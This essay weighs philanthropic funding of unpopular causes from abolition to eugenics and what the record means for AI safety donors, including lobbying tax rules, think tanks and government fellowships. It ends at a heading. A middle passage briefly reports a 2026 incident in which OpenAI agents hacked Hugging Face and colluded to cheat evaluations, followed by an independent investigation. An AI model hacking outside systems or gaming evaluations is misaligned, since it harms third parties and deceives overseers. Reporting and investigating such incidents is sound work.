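The American Anti-Slavery Society began in 1833 with money from the New York merchants Arthur and Lewis Tappan and the landowner Gerrit Smith, and small gifts that religious women collected. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *American Anti-Slavery Society*, $30,000 in donations paid for a campaign that sent ministers, legislators, businessmen and judges over a million pieces of literature by mail in ten months. Smith had given the antislavery movement more than $50,000 by the mid-1840s, according to the National Abolition Hall of Fame and Museum's *Gerrit Smith*, and also bought people's freedom directly from slaveholders.

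There were no opinion polls, but the reaction shows how much hostility the cause aroused. In 1834 a New York mob burned Lewis Tappan's belongings in the street while some leading citizens looked on. President Andrew Jackson asked Congress for a law against mailing abolitionist literature, and postmasters in many places removed it without one. Philanthropy Roundtable mentions a $50,000 reward for Lewis's head, and cultureNOW a $100,000 reward for the dead bodies of both brothers, either of which is more than the mailing campaign cost.

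By 1838 the society had 1,350 chapters and an estimated 250,000 members, almost 2% of the population. The donors' money helped build a mass movement, though Philanthropy Roundtable thinks the violence against abolitionists also won them sympathy in the North. Few voters followed Smith into radical politics. In 1848 most of the antislavery Liberty Party joined the more moderate Free Soil Party. Smith ran for president for the remaining faction and got 2,545 votes, or 0.1%, according to the West Virginia Division of Culture and History.

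Slavery ended with the 13th Amendment in 1865, after a civil war. Before the war, Smith was also one of the "Secret Six" who financed John Brown, the abolitionist who led an armed raid on Harpers Ferry, Virginia, in 1859. Smith denied that he had wanted an insurrection, but the National Park Service says there is little doubt that he knew of Brown's plans for military action and helped pay for them.

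Abolition is the strongest case for donors who defy public opinion, because the enslaved people whose freedom was at stake could not vote. That doesn't justify everything abolitionist donors paid for.

### The contraceptive pill

In 1951 the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger got the biologist Gregory Pincus a tiny Planned Parenthood grant to study hormones as a contraceptive. PBS's *A Timeline of Contraception* records that the drug company Searle refused to invest and that Planned Parenthood decided the work was too risky to continue. Katharine McCormick, who had a biology degree and controlled a $15 million inheritance, rescued the project. She wrote Pincus a cheque for $40,000 at their first meeting in June 1953, according to PBS's *Katharine Dexter McCormick (1875-1967)*. She then gave $150,000 to $180,000 a year, and over $2 million in all, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's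 *Spawning Birth Control*.

Thirty states restricted the sale or advertising of contraceptives at the time, and as late as 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower said that birth control was "not our business". But legislators and drug companies lagged behind the public, and McCormick was not far ahead of it. In a 1937 Gallup poll cited in Catholics for Choice's *A Half Century of Defiance*, 73% wanted government health clinics to provide birth control to married people who asked for it. By the 1950s Americans were spending an estimated $200 million a year on contraceptives.

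McCormick paid for a trial of 50 women in Massachusetts, none of whom ovulated while taking the drug. Because state law made it a felony to provide contraceptives, Pincus and his colleague John Rock presented the trial as a fertility study. They moved to Puerto Rico in 1956 for larger trials. They continued after the medical director there reported that the pill prevented pregnancy but had too many side effects to be generally acceptable. Ms. Magazine's *The Forgotten Mother of the Contraceptive Pill* (2025) calls the early human trials "profoundly inhumane and exploitative". McCormick repeatedly urged the researchers to go faster but bore none of the medical risk.

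The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the pill as a contraceptive in May 1960, based on trials with 897 women. Over half a million American women were already taking it, officially for menstrual disorders. By September 1962 Searle had received reports of 132 blood clots, including 11 deaths, though it said there was no conclusive evidence that the pill had caused them. Using contraception remained a crime in Connecticut until 1965, when the Supreme Court decided *Griswold v. Connecticut*, which the Feminist Majority Foundation credits with establishing the right to birth control. By then millions of women had used the pill.

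### Same-sex marriage

In 2004, eleven funders formed the Civil Marriage Collaborative to win same-sex marriage state by state. The collaborative, which eventually had 14 member institutions, pooled over $20 million, according to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors. Its members invested more than $153 million in total. The pooled grants went to 501(c)(3) organisations, which used them mainly to change people's minds and did very little legislative advocacy. Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution is slightly larger than the members' $153 million total, before adjusting for inflation.

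A majority of Americans opposed same-sex marriage in 2001. By 2015, when the Supreme Court extended it nationwide, 57% supported it. Candid's *Funding the Marriage Equality Movement* calls the collaborative one of the key funders behind that change. The timing fits, but opinion might have moved anyway as more people came to know gay couples. Comparing states where the funders spent a lot with states where they spent little would not show whether the money changed opinion, because funders would naturally choose states where they thought opinion was likely to change.

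### Eugenics and population control

Eugenicists wanted to improve human heredity by controlling who had children. Mary Harriman, the widow of a railway magnate, paid to set up the Eugenics Record Office on Long Island in 1910, and the Carnegie Institution, a research body endowed by Andrew Carnegie, later took it over. The office cost $546,833 in the Harriman years and $474,015 in the next 22 years under Carnegie, according to accounts reproduced in the DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*. The New York Times' *Harriman philanthropy to have a board of scientific directors* mentions additional help from John D. Rockefeller.

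Supporting eugenics was respectable when these donors funded it. Philanthropy Daily quotes the geneticist Adam Rutherford as saying that eugenics had widespread support "across political and class divides". *Statement on Eugenics Research* (Isaacs, 2020), the Carnegie Institution's own account of its past, reports that the institution's researchers helped lead the movement for more than 30 years with the backing of mainstream American scientists. Insisting on expert consensus would therefore not have deterred a funder from supporting eugenics.

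The money paid for research and family records, but Hudson Institute's *Carnegie's Midnight Confession* also calls the office a "highly effective lobbying hub" for sterilisation laws and limits on immigration. More than half the states had sterilisation laws by the late 1920s, and those states eventually sterilised over 65,000 people, according to Jewish Currents' *American Eugenics and German Nazism*. The donors didn't start this on their own, since Indiana had passed a sterilisation law in 1907, three years before the office opened.

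In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law and allowed the state to sterilise a young woman named Carrie Buck. A 1938 Iowa newspaper article, transcribed in Exploring Microfilm's *February 1938 (Des Moines Register)*, said that because of her case there was "no longer any doubt" that states had this right. Eugenics therefore passed Reich's test for donors' experiments, because elected legislatures adopted it and the Supreme Court approved. Public adoption can stop a donor from imposing an idea alone, but it didn't protect people whom the majority was also willing to harm.

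The Carnegie Institution closed the Eugenics Record Office at the end of 1939, four years after an outside review found the office's records of little use for studying heredity. Carnegie's president, Eric Isaacs, apologised for the work in 2020, and the Rockefeller Foundation has since said it is reckoning with its own part in eugenics.

Foundations took up the issue of population growth after the Second World War. John D. Rockefeller III founded the Population Council in 1952, and the Ford Foundation became a major supporter of the council and of family planning in India. Most of this money went to research, training and voluntary contraception, but some governments that received help later used coercion. After Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in 1975, her government sterilised about eight million people in one year, many of them under threats or force. Voters removed her in 1977,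 partly out of anger at the campaign. The foundations had not ordered the sterilisations, so they were less directly responsible than Carnegie had been for the Eugenics Record Office. But they had spent two decades helping to persuade governments that slowing population growth was urgent, and Indian voters could not remove them as they had removed Gandhi.

### The Gates Foundation's teacher evaluations

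From the 2009–10 school year, the Gates Foundation paid three large school districts and four charter school organisations to rate teachers by classroom observation and pupils' test results. The schools used the ratings in decisions about hiring, pay, training and dismissal. According to Education Week's *An Expensive Experiment* (2018), the foundation gave $212 million of the $575 million cost, and the districts had to put up matching funds. Other people therefore paid for much of a donor's idea. Lechterman noted that ordinary people liked such reforms much less than the wealthy did.

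The foundation also paid the RAND Corporation and the American Institutes for Research to evaluate the programme independently. *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018) found that the schools had adopted the new ratings, but that with minor exceptions their pupils did not do dramatically better than pupils at similar schools outside the programme. It suggested several possible reasons, including incomplete implementation, too little time, and a mistaken theory of how schools improve. Education Next's *What Have We Learned from the Gates-Funded Teacher Evaluation Reforms?* argues that the more valuable findings concern what happened when schools tried to carry out the reforms.

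The evaluation could have missed a benefit because other schools were changing how they evaluated teachers at about the same time. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* avoids this problem by comparing states that adopted such reforms at different times. It finds no average effect on pupils, and its estimates are precise enough to rule out a rise of even 1 percentage point in high school graduation or college enrolment.

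Reich expects public adoption to follow an experiment, but in this case some of it came before the final results. States adopted reforms similar to those in the Gates programme under pressure from the Obama administration, which left office more than a year before the programme's final report came out.

### How little the successes prove about money

Before Open Philanthropy became a large funder of policy work, Karnofsky (2013) looked for a general answer in *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*. He counted a project as a success if it caused a change in public policy, and treated whether the change was good as a separate question. By his definition, the Eugenics Record Office would be a success if its work brought about even some of the sterilisation laws.

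Karnofsky could not answer even this narrower question. He asked three specialists, including Teles, whether anyone had studied a large number of philanthropic efforts to change policy, and concluded that he wouldn't find one. The most prominent claims were also the hardest to check. Foundations and other donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over decades on the campaign for health care reform that ended in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, but so many other people had worked for the law that he could not isolate the money's effect.

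Karnofsky's most detailed example was the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's campaign against smoking, which began in 1991 and cost about $700 million. An evaluation for the foundation estimated that the campaign had reduced the number of smokers by 5.3 million to 14.2 million. That works out at $49 to $132 per person, which would be remarkably cheap. But if the foundation was responsible for only a tenth of the reduction, the cost per person would be ten times as high. He warned that he hadn't vetted the figures and gave them only to illustrate the kind of claim that people make.

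He was still optimistic about policy work, because a given sum seemed to achieve more there than in aid or science. A philanthropist who spent $1 billion a year on policy work would outspend the top 18 American think tanks combined. Someone who accepts the political-equality objection could cite the same figure as a reason for alarm.

### Why the winners are easier to remember

People who argue from history choose their examples after they know the outcome. Suppose donors have backed 200 unpopular causes, of which 20 were right. If later writers remember 80% of those 20 and 5% of the rest, they will describe 16 good causes and 9 bad or useless ones. A reader would conclude that such donors are right 64% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. A critic who collects only scandals would make the opposite mistake. Nobody has a full list of the causes donors have backed, so the real success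 rate is unknown and can't be worked out from famous cases.

This happens even with one person. People cite Smith as a donor with moral foresight because of abolition, and seldom count his other causes. Before he became an abolitionist, he supported colonisation, the plan to send free Black Americans abroad. He was also a leading figure in temperance societies, and the temperance movement eventually won a constitutional ban on alcohol that the country repealed after fourteen years. In the 1840s he set out to give 120,000 acres of the Adirondacks to some 3,000 Black New Yorkers, but the settlement never became what he had hoped.

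Short accounts of philanthropy also tend to simplify what donors did. GiveWell commissioned the historian Benjamin Soskis to study the Health Care for the Homeless programme, partly because people kept recommending it as one of philanthropy's clearest successes. Soskis found a more complicated story than the one in a published list of 100 philanthropic successes, which had made the donors' role look relatively larger, but he still gave them significant credit.

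Winning can also change the standard by which people judge a cause. Most Americans now think the funders of the same-sex marriage campaign were right, but they might not if the campaign had failed and opinion had stayed where it was in 2001. In 1938 a newspaper reader could have thought Harriman was ahead of her time.

### Majorities and courts

The six causes also gained authority in different ways, and only some of them did so by persuading a majority.

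| Cause | What gave it authority | Majority support by then? |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition | constitutional amendment, 1865 | only after secession and war had changed the electorate |
| The pill | FDA approval, 1960, and Supreme Court, 1965 | yes, for birth control in general |
| Same-sex marriage | state decisions, then Supreme Court, 2015 | yes, 57% |
| Eugenic sterilisation | state legislatures, then Supreme Court, 1927 | broad support, but no polls |
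| Mass sterilisation in India | government orders under emergency rule | no, voters removed the government |
| Teacher evaluation | school districts and states, with federal pressure | unclear |

Same-sex marriage comes closest to the pattern that defenders of donors describe, in which a few funders back an unpopular cause, most people come to support it, and the law follows. Even there, a court made the final decision. A court ruling is not a reliable sign that a donor was right, since the Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's ban on contraception for married couples but had earlier allowed Virginia to sterilize Carrie Buck against her will.

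AI safety funders could hardly win through the courts in the same way. A couple who cannot marry can ask a judge to protect their rights, but it is hard to see who could sue over a 10% chance of extinction. Funders who want binding rules on AI developers will probably have to persuade legislators and voters.

### Which cases resemble AI risk

Most opponents of abolition knew roughly what slavery involved but disagreed with the Tappans about whether Black people were entitled to freedom. Opponents of same-sex marriage likewise disagreed with its supporters about how the law should treat couples they could see around them. With AI, almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible, and the argument is mainly about how likely it is and whether the funded work reduces that risk. The abolitionists' record is a good reason to let unpopular donors spend their money, but it isn't evidence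 that AI safety donors are right about the risk.

Eugenics and population control are less comfortable comparisons, because both relied on forecasts of danger to a whole society. Eugenicists predicted that the population would degenerate if the "unfit" went on having children. In the 1960s some experts predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade, which did not happen. In both cases, well-informed people thought the danger too urgent to wait for everyone to agree. Forecasts about AI rest on different evidence, so these cases don't show that they are wrong. The worst harm came when governments acted on the earlier forecasts by taking control of the bodies of poor and powerless people. Alignment research does nothing of the kind, and a licensing law would mostly restrict rich companies. But the comparison is a reason to be careful about any emergency power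 a funder might ask a government to use.

The pill is a closer model for technical research on AI safety. McCormick paid for work that government and industry had neglected, most of the public already sympathised with its purpose, and a regulator judged the result. Americans today also support rules for AI, though they don't rank it among their main concerns. But Pincus could test whether his drug worked by giving it to 50 women, and nobody can yet run an equivalent trial on AI systems more capable than today's.

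Eugenics was scientific research too, so donors who fund science can still make terrible mistakes. Carnegie's money had supported the Eugenics Record Office for well over a decade before outside reviewers dismissed its records. The Gates Foundation arranged an outside evaluation while its programme was running and published the embarrassing result. AI safety funders could do the same for their research grants, though the evaluators would need to come from outside the small circle of people those funders pay.

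## Whether paying for advocacy differs from paying for research

The same donors paid for the Eugenics Record Office to collect family records and to campaign for sterilisation laws. Many people would object more strongly to the campaigning. Research adds to what citizens and officials can know, and they can ignore it, whereas advocacy is an attempt to decide what the state does. If that distinction is sound, AI safety funders need much less justification for supporting a laboratory than for supporting a campaign to license AI developers.

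Reich treats the difference between funding advocacy and funding research as one of degree, because he thinks donors become more dangerous to democracy the closer they come to changing public policy. At the Asterisk debate he drew a firmer line only around partisan activity, which is legal for Americans to fund but which he would call political giving, not philanthropy. Much AI policy work falls in between. For example, a group that seeks votes from both parties for a licensing law isn't partisan, but it also isn't running an experiment for the public to judge.

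### The line in US tax law

Tax officials can't grade spending by how much it endangers democracy, so they rely on a definition of lobbying and limits on how much of it each kind of organisation may do. Public charities may do some, and most can choose to follow the formula in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. It allows a charity to spend 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying and a smaller share of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity with a $10 million budget could spend $650,000, or 6.5%, while one with a $100 million budget could spend only 1%. A charity that exceeds its limit owes a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it lobbies too much over four years.

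Private foundations get no lobbying allowance. The IRS taxes what they spend on direct lobbying, which means contacting legislators about a bill, and on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to do so. According to Family Foundation Advisor (2016), the tax is 20% of the amount spent, and a manager who knowingly agreed to the spending owes another 5%, up to $10,000. A 501(c)(4) may lobby as its "sole or primary activity", in the IRS's words, but its donors get no deduction.

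The biggest exception to the tax on foundations is for "nonpartisan analysis, study or research", which, despite its name, may take a side. In one IRS example, a foundation's report on pesticides concludes that legislators should act promptly to regulate them. The report qualifies if it also gives the advantages of pesticides, so that readers can reach their own conclusions, but a project that gathers only evidence of harm and backs pending bills does not. Alliance for Justice's *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules* recommends the exception to nonprofits as a way to "maximize their advocacy while minimizing their lobbying expenses".

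Foundations may also give technical advice when a legislative committee asks for it in writing. A request from a single senator isn't enough, and the answer must be available to every member of the committee.

The tax definition of lobbying covers only legislation. Attempts to influence an executive agency or a court don't count, as the law firm Adler & Colvin explains. A foundation could therefore pay people to press the Commerce Department for tighter export controls on AI chips without owing the tax on lobbying, although those controls bind companies just as a statute would.

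### One grant on either side of the line

Suppose a foundation wants a charity to study whether Congress should require licences for advanced AI. The charity budgets $200,000 for the project, including $20,000 for persuading legislators. The table applies three examples from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) to this case.

| What the foundation does | Amount taxed |
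|---|---|
| Gives $150,000 without earmarking any of it for lobbying | none |
| Gives $200,000 without earmarking any of it for lobbying | $20,000 |
| Gives $150,000 and tells the charity to spend $20,000 of it on lobbying | $20,000 |

A foundation owes no tax if it doesn't earmark money for lobbying and gives no more than the non-lobbying part of the project costs, which here is $180,000. Otherwise it owes 20% of the taxed amount, or $4,000. But the charity does the same study and the same lobbying in every case. When the foundation owes nothing, other donors officially pay for the lobbying, and they can afford to because the foundation has covered most of the study.

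Whether a study counts as research or lobbying also depends on its wording. A study that presents the evidence fairly can conclude that a pending Senate bill is badly needed, and even name the undecided committee members, and still count as research. It becomes lobbying if it ends by telling readers to write to those senators. This distinction between identifying legislators and directly urging people to act remains in the current Code of Federal Regulations.

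The way an organisation distributes its work can also affect how much of the cost counts as lobbying. In another example from the Code of Federal Regulations, an organisation spends $5,000 on a report about illegal drugs, mainly for use in a lobbying campaign. It then mails the report to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to contact legislators. If it has barely circulated the report otherwise, the whole cost counts as lobbying. If it first sends the report to universities and newspapers without the appeal, only the cost of the letter, copying and mailing counts. The rule at least gives campaigners a reason to publish their evidence where critics can find it.

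### From studies to elections

*The Role of Philanthropic Funding in Politics* (Karnofsky, 2013) lists the ways a donor could turn money into influence over policy, including activities that charities can't legally carry out. The list runs from paying for studies, the least direct, to supporting candidates, the most direct. In between are networks of like-minded people, efforts to influence the media, grassroots organising, lawsuits and lobbying.

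AI safety money now reaches most of that range. Open Philanthropy's grants include research at the University of Texas at Austin on AI safety and computational complexity (how hard problems are for computers to solve), and $240,597 for an AI chip export control initiative at the Institute for Security and Technology. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for policy research, training and general support of organisations.

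Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4) that Longterm Wiki describes as focused on preventing catastrophic risks, is closer to the direct end. Its 2024 tax return, reproduced by Impala, lists $1.4 million for advocacy and lobbying. The return lists policy research separately, but part of the research's stated purpose is to advance the group's own policy agenda. Election spending by groups such as Public First Action is the most direct. That group had raised over $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

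| Activity | Example in AI safety | Would a private foundation owe the tax? |
|---|---|---|
| Academic research | complexity theory at the University of Texas | no |
| Training and networks | MATS | no |
| Work on agency rules | chip export controls | no |
| Lobbying Congress | Americans for Responsible Innovation | yes, if it earmarked the grant for lobbying |
| Elections | Public First Action | yes, if it paid for campaigning |

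Karnofsky thought the link between money and policy was "perhaps most powerful" when it was indirect, long-term and complex. If he was right, a donor who pays only for research may end up with more influence than one who pays lobbyists.

### Three cases that blur the line

Lobbying consists partly of research. Karnofsky was persuaded by a theory that treats it as a "legislative subsidy", in which lobbyists give expertise, analysis and arguments to lawmakers who already share their values. A think tank that briefs a sympathetic senator does much the same thing. Karnofsky (2013), in *How to Approach Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, also reported advice that donors should worry less about whether a particular reform is feasible and ask, "Can I strengthen the groups that share my general perspective?" Those groups can include research centres. Karnofsky found much to recommend this advice, but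 warned that a group might no longer agree with the donor by the time it had any influence.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is the largest example in AI policy. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in 2023 that almost all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy. By then, CSET experts had testified to Congress about existential risk from AI, and its founding director, Jason Matheny, had gone on to oversee technology and national security policy in the Biden White House.

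A charity using the IRS formula can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, so spending $97 million would take at least 97 years. The law sets no such limit on creating an institution to inform legislators, and it treats much of that institution's contact with officials as part of its research. In one of the regulation's examples, a foundation gives a university a grant for pesticide research, and the university uses some of the money to send someone to testify on a bill. The foundation owes no tax, because the budget it relied on contained no lobbying.

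By 2023 Matheny was running RAND, which received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that April for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. He could decide how to spend both grants. Also in April, RAND's Jeff Alstott circulated the licensing proposal that he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. Politico reported that he described it as "not a RAND report" and that it was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. In September Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post.

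RAND said the grants had no bearing on its recommendations, and Politico didn't report that Open Philanthropy had asked for the proposal or paid for it specifically. The proposal might not have counted as lobbying under tax law if it discussed the evidence fully and fairly. But within a few months the same expert had worked as a researcher, drafted a law and argued for tighter regulation, while his employer had a large grant to study the subject. It is hard to tell which of those activities the grant made possible.

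The 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents is different again, because the researchers did a job that a public agency might have done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026) explains that three outside researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises after the agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was on contract to METR.

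According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, OpenAI didn't pay the investigators but gave them credits to use its models, and they used about $400,000 worth. Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving the previous November. The grant was for technical research, not for investigating accidents, but it helped sustain an organisation that had someone qualified to investigate one.

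TNW called the result the closest thing to an independent audit of a leading AI company's worst incident. The federal agency that investigates airliner crashes in the United States can legally demand evidence, whereas these researchers depended on OpenAI's invitation. Berger told Smith that Redwood's kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that government AI institutes have struggled to keep their staff. He thinks philanthropy can build that expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators may later hire the same people.

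METR also campaigns for this kind of work. Soon after the hack, The Decoder reported that METR wanted AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour and submit the most serious to independent investigation. Its staff then carried out one of the investigations it was calling for. This is another case of one organisation doing both research and advocacy, though that doesn't make its findings wrong.

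### What a line would protect

One argument for distinguishing research from advocacy is that other researchers can check a published study and opponents can use it, whereas a television advertisement or a private meeting with a senator's staff is rarely as useful to the other side. For example, the Gates Foundation paid RAND to help evaluate its teacher ratings, and the disappointing results gave the programme's critics better evidence than they could have afforded to collect themselves.

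Mistakes in research are also easier to contain. If a study of AI risk has an error, someone can publish a correction before anyone acts on it. But if a donor helps pass a law based on the error, companies and their customers have to live with that law until legislators repeal it, which they may never do.

These are good reasons to value research, but the Washington cases don't divide neatly into research and advocacy when judged by them.

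| Work | Was it public? | Could opponents check it? | Who decided what to do next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's published reports | yes | mostly | legislators and officials |
| Alstott's licensing proposal | no | only if someone showed it to them | Congress |
| Alstott's Senate testimony | yes | yes | Congress |
| Investigation at OpenAI | yes | partly | the company and any regulator |

Alstott's testimony was an open attempt to influence senators, yet it rates better in the table than the proposal he asked people to keep off the internet, because opponents could read the testimony and ask to reply. A researcher at a respected institution had written the proposal, but opponents couldn't answer a document they didn't know about.

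The investigation does well on publication, but outsiders would find it harder to check. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where their report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This is reassuring, but sceptics can't spend six days inside the company, as the investigators did, to test their account of what the agents did.

Research and advocacy both leave the decision to someone else, so that doesn't distinguish them very well either. Neither a lobbyist nor a think-tank scholar can vote in the Senate. Advocates usually put more pressure on legislators, but a legislator who hears the same advice from every available specialist may feel pressure too.

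### Whether funders shape conclusions or choose questions

If funders can push researchers towards particular conclusions, a study is less valuable to everyone else. Medicine gives reason to worry, because drug trials paid for by the manufacturer favour its product more often than other trials do. But the manufacturer makes money from a favourable result, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna would presumably be relieved to learn that AI was safe. Staff and grantees who have built careers on AI risk might find that harder to accept.

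Think tanks deny that donors influence them. CSET told Politico that it had "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations, and said that some of its researchers emphasised present harms. RAND said it had strict rules against interference by funders. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said that many of its AI policy grantees did not particularly share its concern about catastrophic risk. These statements are weak evidence, because the organisations would be expected to make them whether or not they were true. RAND's evaluation for Gates is better evidence, because RAND published a result that its funder would not have wanted. But this is one case, and an evaluator on a fixed contract has less to lose than a centre that relies on one donor for nearly all its income.

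Goss, of Duke University, assembled data on almost 200 leading philanthropists and documented how billionaires use their money and connections to pursue controversial policies, from deficit reduction to gun regulation. This research shows that many donors want to change policy, but not that a grant changed what a scholar concluded, so it doesn't settle whether paying for advocacy differs from paying for research.

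Paying for research is hard to tell apart from paying for advocacy because funders choose whom to support. Imagine 100 AI policy experts, half in favour of licensing and half against. A funder supports 20 of them, 18 in favour and two against, and each of those 20 writes five reports a year. The other 80 write one each. Of the 180 reports, 122 support licensing, or 68%, although nobody has changed their mind. A researcher who only compared funding with conclusions would find a strong association and might mistake it for evidence that funders had pressured the experts. Following the same experts before and after they received grants would be a better test.

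A funder might choose this way innocently, because it thinks the 18 are asking the right questions. In 2013 Karnofsky was still unsure how closely grantees should agree with their funder. He noted that requiring closer agreement would leave fewer groups to support, but that a group that only roughly agreed might later work against the funder's goals. Open Philanthropy's grant to RAND, for research on "potential risks from advanced AI", set the research topic before anyone had reached a conclusion. Another donor might have asked for a study of what patients would lose if regulation delayed new medicines. Both studies could be honest and accurate, but Congress would still get a lopsided view if only one existed.

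The available evidence supports concern about who gets funded and what they study more than it supports the charge that AI safety funders dictate results. Rules on academic freedom would help protect researchers from pressure but would do little about which questions get studied. Having more funders with different outlooks would do more to address that.

### Openness and the use of state power

*Policy Advocates*, Paul Brest's 2013 reply to Reich in Boston Review, argues against confining foundations to research and traditional charity. Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation, gave the example of foundation-funded campaigns against smoking and greenhouse gas emissions, which faced heavy advertising and lobbying by the industries concerned. He conceded that conservative foundations had spent heavily on think tanks that promoted deregulation, and that this might reduce pluralism.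 But he saw no politically or constitutionally plausible standard for separating advocacy that helps pluralism from advocacy that harms it. He thought foundations' advocacy did more good than harm, but admitted to some discomfort at resting a policy on such a "volatile prediction".

His argument also applies to AI. If donors could pay only for research, companies could keep lobbying against safety rules while the groups that support those rules lost much of their money. Karnofsky became more comfortable with political giving for a similar reason, because small, organised interests often have far more resources than the larger public that would benefit from change. This reasoning supports letting donors pay advocates to make their case in public, but it doesn't justify hiding the case, or who is paying for it, from the other side. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about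 who’s funding them* objects to AI groups on both sides of the debate using the 501(c)(4) form to obscure their donors.

Openness matters most when a grant could lead the government to compel someone to do something. A mathematician who keeps a failed proof private does other citizens little harm. But a licensing law would bind people who disagree with it, so they need a chance to object while legislators can still change the draft. The tax rules fit this standard poorly, because they treat a foundation's appeal to voters about a bill as lobbying but allow the foundation to press an agency privately for a binding regulation.

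Funders could adopt a better rule without waiting for Congress by requiring grantees to publish any legislative or regulatory proposal when they share it with officials, and to name the funder on it. They could also pay critics to examine the proposals closest to becoming law. For incidents like the one at Hugging Face, a public agency could choose the investigators and give them a legal right to the evidence, even if some investigators still came from groups built with philanthropic money.

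## Paying for staff inside government

Donors can also pay the salaries of people who work in government. In these secondments, an outside body provides the money and a government office supervises the work. Unlike a lobbyist, who has to ask a senator's staff for a meeting, a seconded expert works alongside those staff and may write the briefings for such meetings. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy helped to start, runs the best-known programme of this kind in AI policy.

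### The rules for agencies and for Congress

Press accounts often trace all such placements to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* both report that the Act lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill. The statute, as published by GovInfo, lists executive agencies, military departments, courts and some legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not members' offices or congressional committees. The federal Office of Personnel Management can add "similar agencies" to the list.

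eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* describes temporary exchanges of employees between executive agencies and states, universities and other eligible organisations. PolicyRisk's *Title 5, §3371* lists nonprofits that advise or train governments or universities among the eligible organisations. An assignment can last two years, and the agency head can extend it by up to two more, according to the copy of the law on CustomsMobile. The agency and the outside organisation agree on how to split the salary.

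People on these assignments must follow the federal conflict-of-interest law, which bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances or their employer's. The law doesn't cover policy goals, so a nonprofit that wants tighter controls on AI chips but earns nothing from them can second someone to the office that writes the controls.

Congress has its own rules for fellows paid by outside sponsors. The House Ethics Committee lets members accept them if a body unaffiliated with the member's office runs the programme. The sponsor should be willing to state its sponsorship in writing. Members can't raise money for programmes that place fellows in their own offices, but they can select or approve the fellows. These fellows are not House employees, but the committee recommends that offices hold them to House rules. In the Senate, a fellow's supervisor must tell the Select Committee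 on Ethics who pays the fellow and how much.

Under the House Ethics Committee's guidance on conflicts of interest, the arrangement must not give "undue advantage to special interests", and members should not assign a fellow duties that directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor. How strict this is depends on what "benefit" means. Few AI policy fellows from a nonprofit would break the rule if it means money, but if it includes getting a law the sponsor wants, a chemist sponsored by a scientific society could hardly work on research budgets. The guidance refers to the sponsoring organisation, not its donors, so Horizon could comply even if its largest donor cared deeply about a bill.

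### How Horizon began and who pays for it

Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, had the idea for the Horizon fellowship while recruiting for CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that technical experts without policy experience were risky to hire, and that few programmes offered them that experience. He had never run a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the fellowship as a trial and set aside nearly $3 million for the 2022 class. Its spokesperson told Politico that Horizon's founders worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own legal entity, but that even during that time Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows.

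Horizon then became an independent nonprofit, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to it from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. The three largest gave most of the money:

| Grantmaker | Amount | Year | Share of recorded grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $11.8 million | 2023 | 39% |
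| National Philanthropic Trust | $7.5 million | 2024 | 25% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6.5 million | 2022 | 21% |

The second and third are sponsors of donor-advised funds, so Coefficient Giving may have recommended some of their grants too, which would raise its share of Horizon's income above 39%. Horizon's other donors include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. When Politico asked in 2023 what portion of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot didn't answer.

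Horizon seems to have a financial reserve. It spent about $5.2 million in the latest year in Grantable's records, a small part of what it had received. A reserve would make it easier for Horizon to refuse a donor who wanted something in return.

### Where the fellows go

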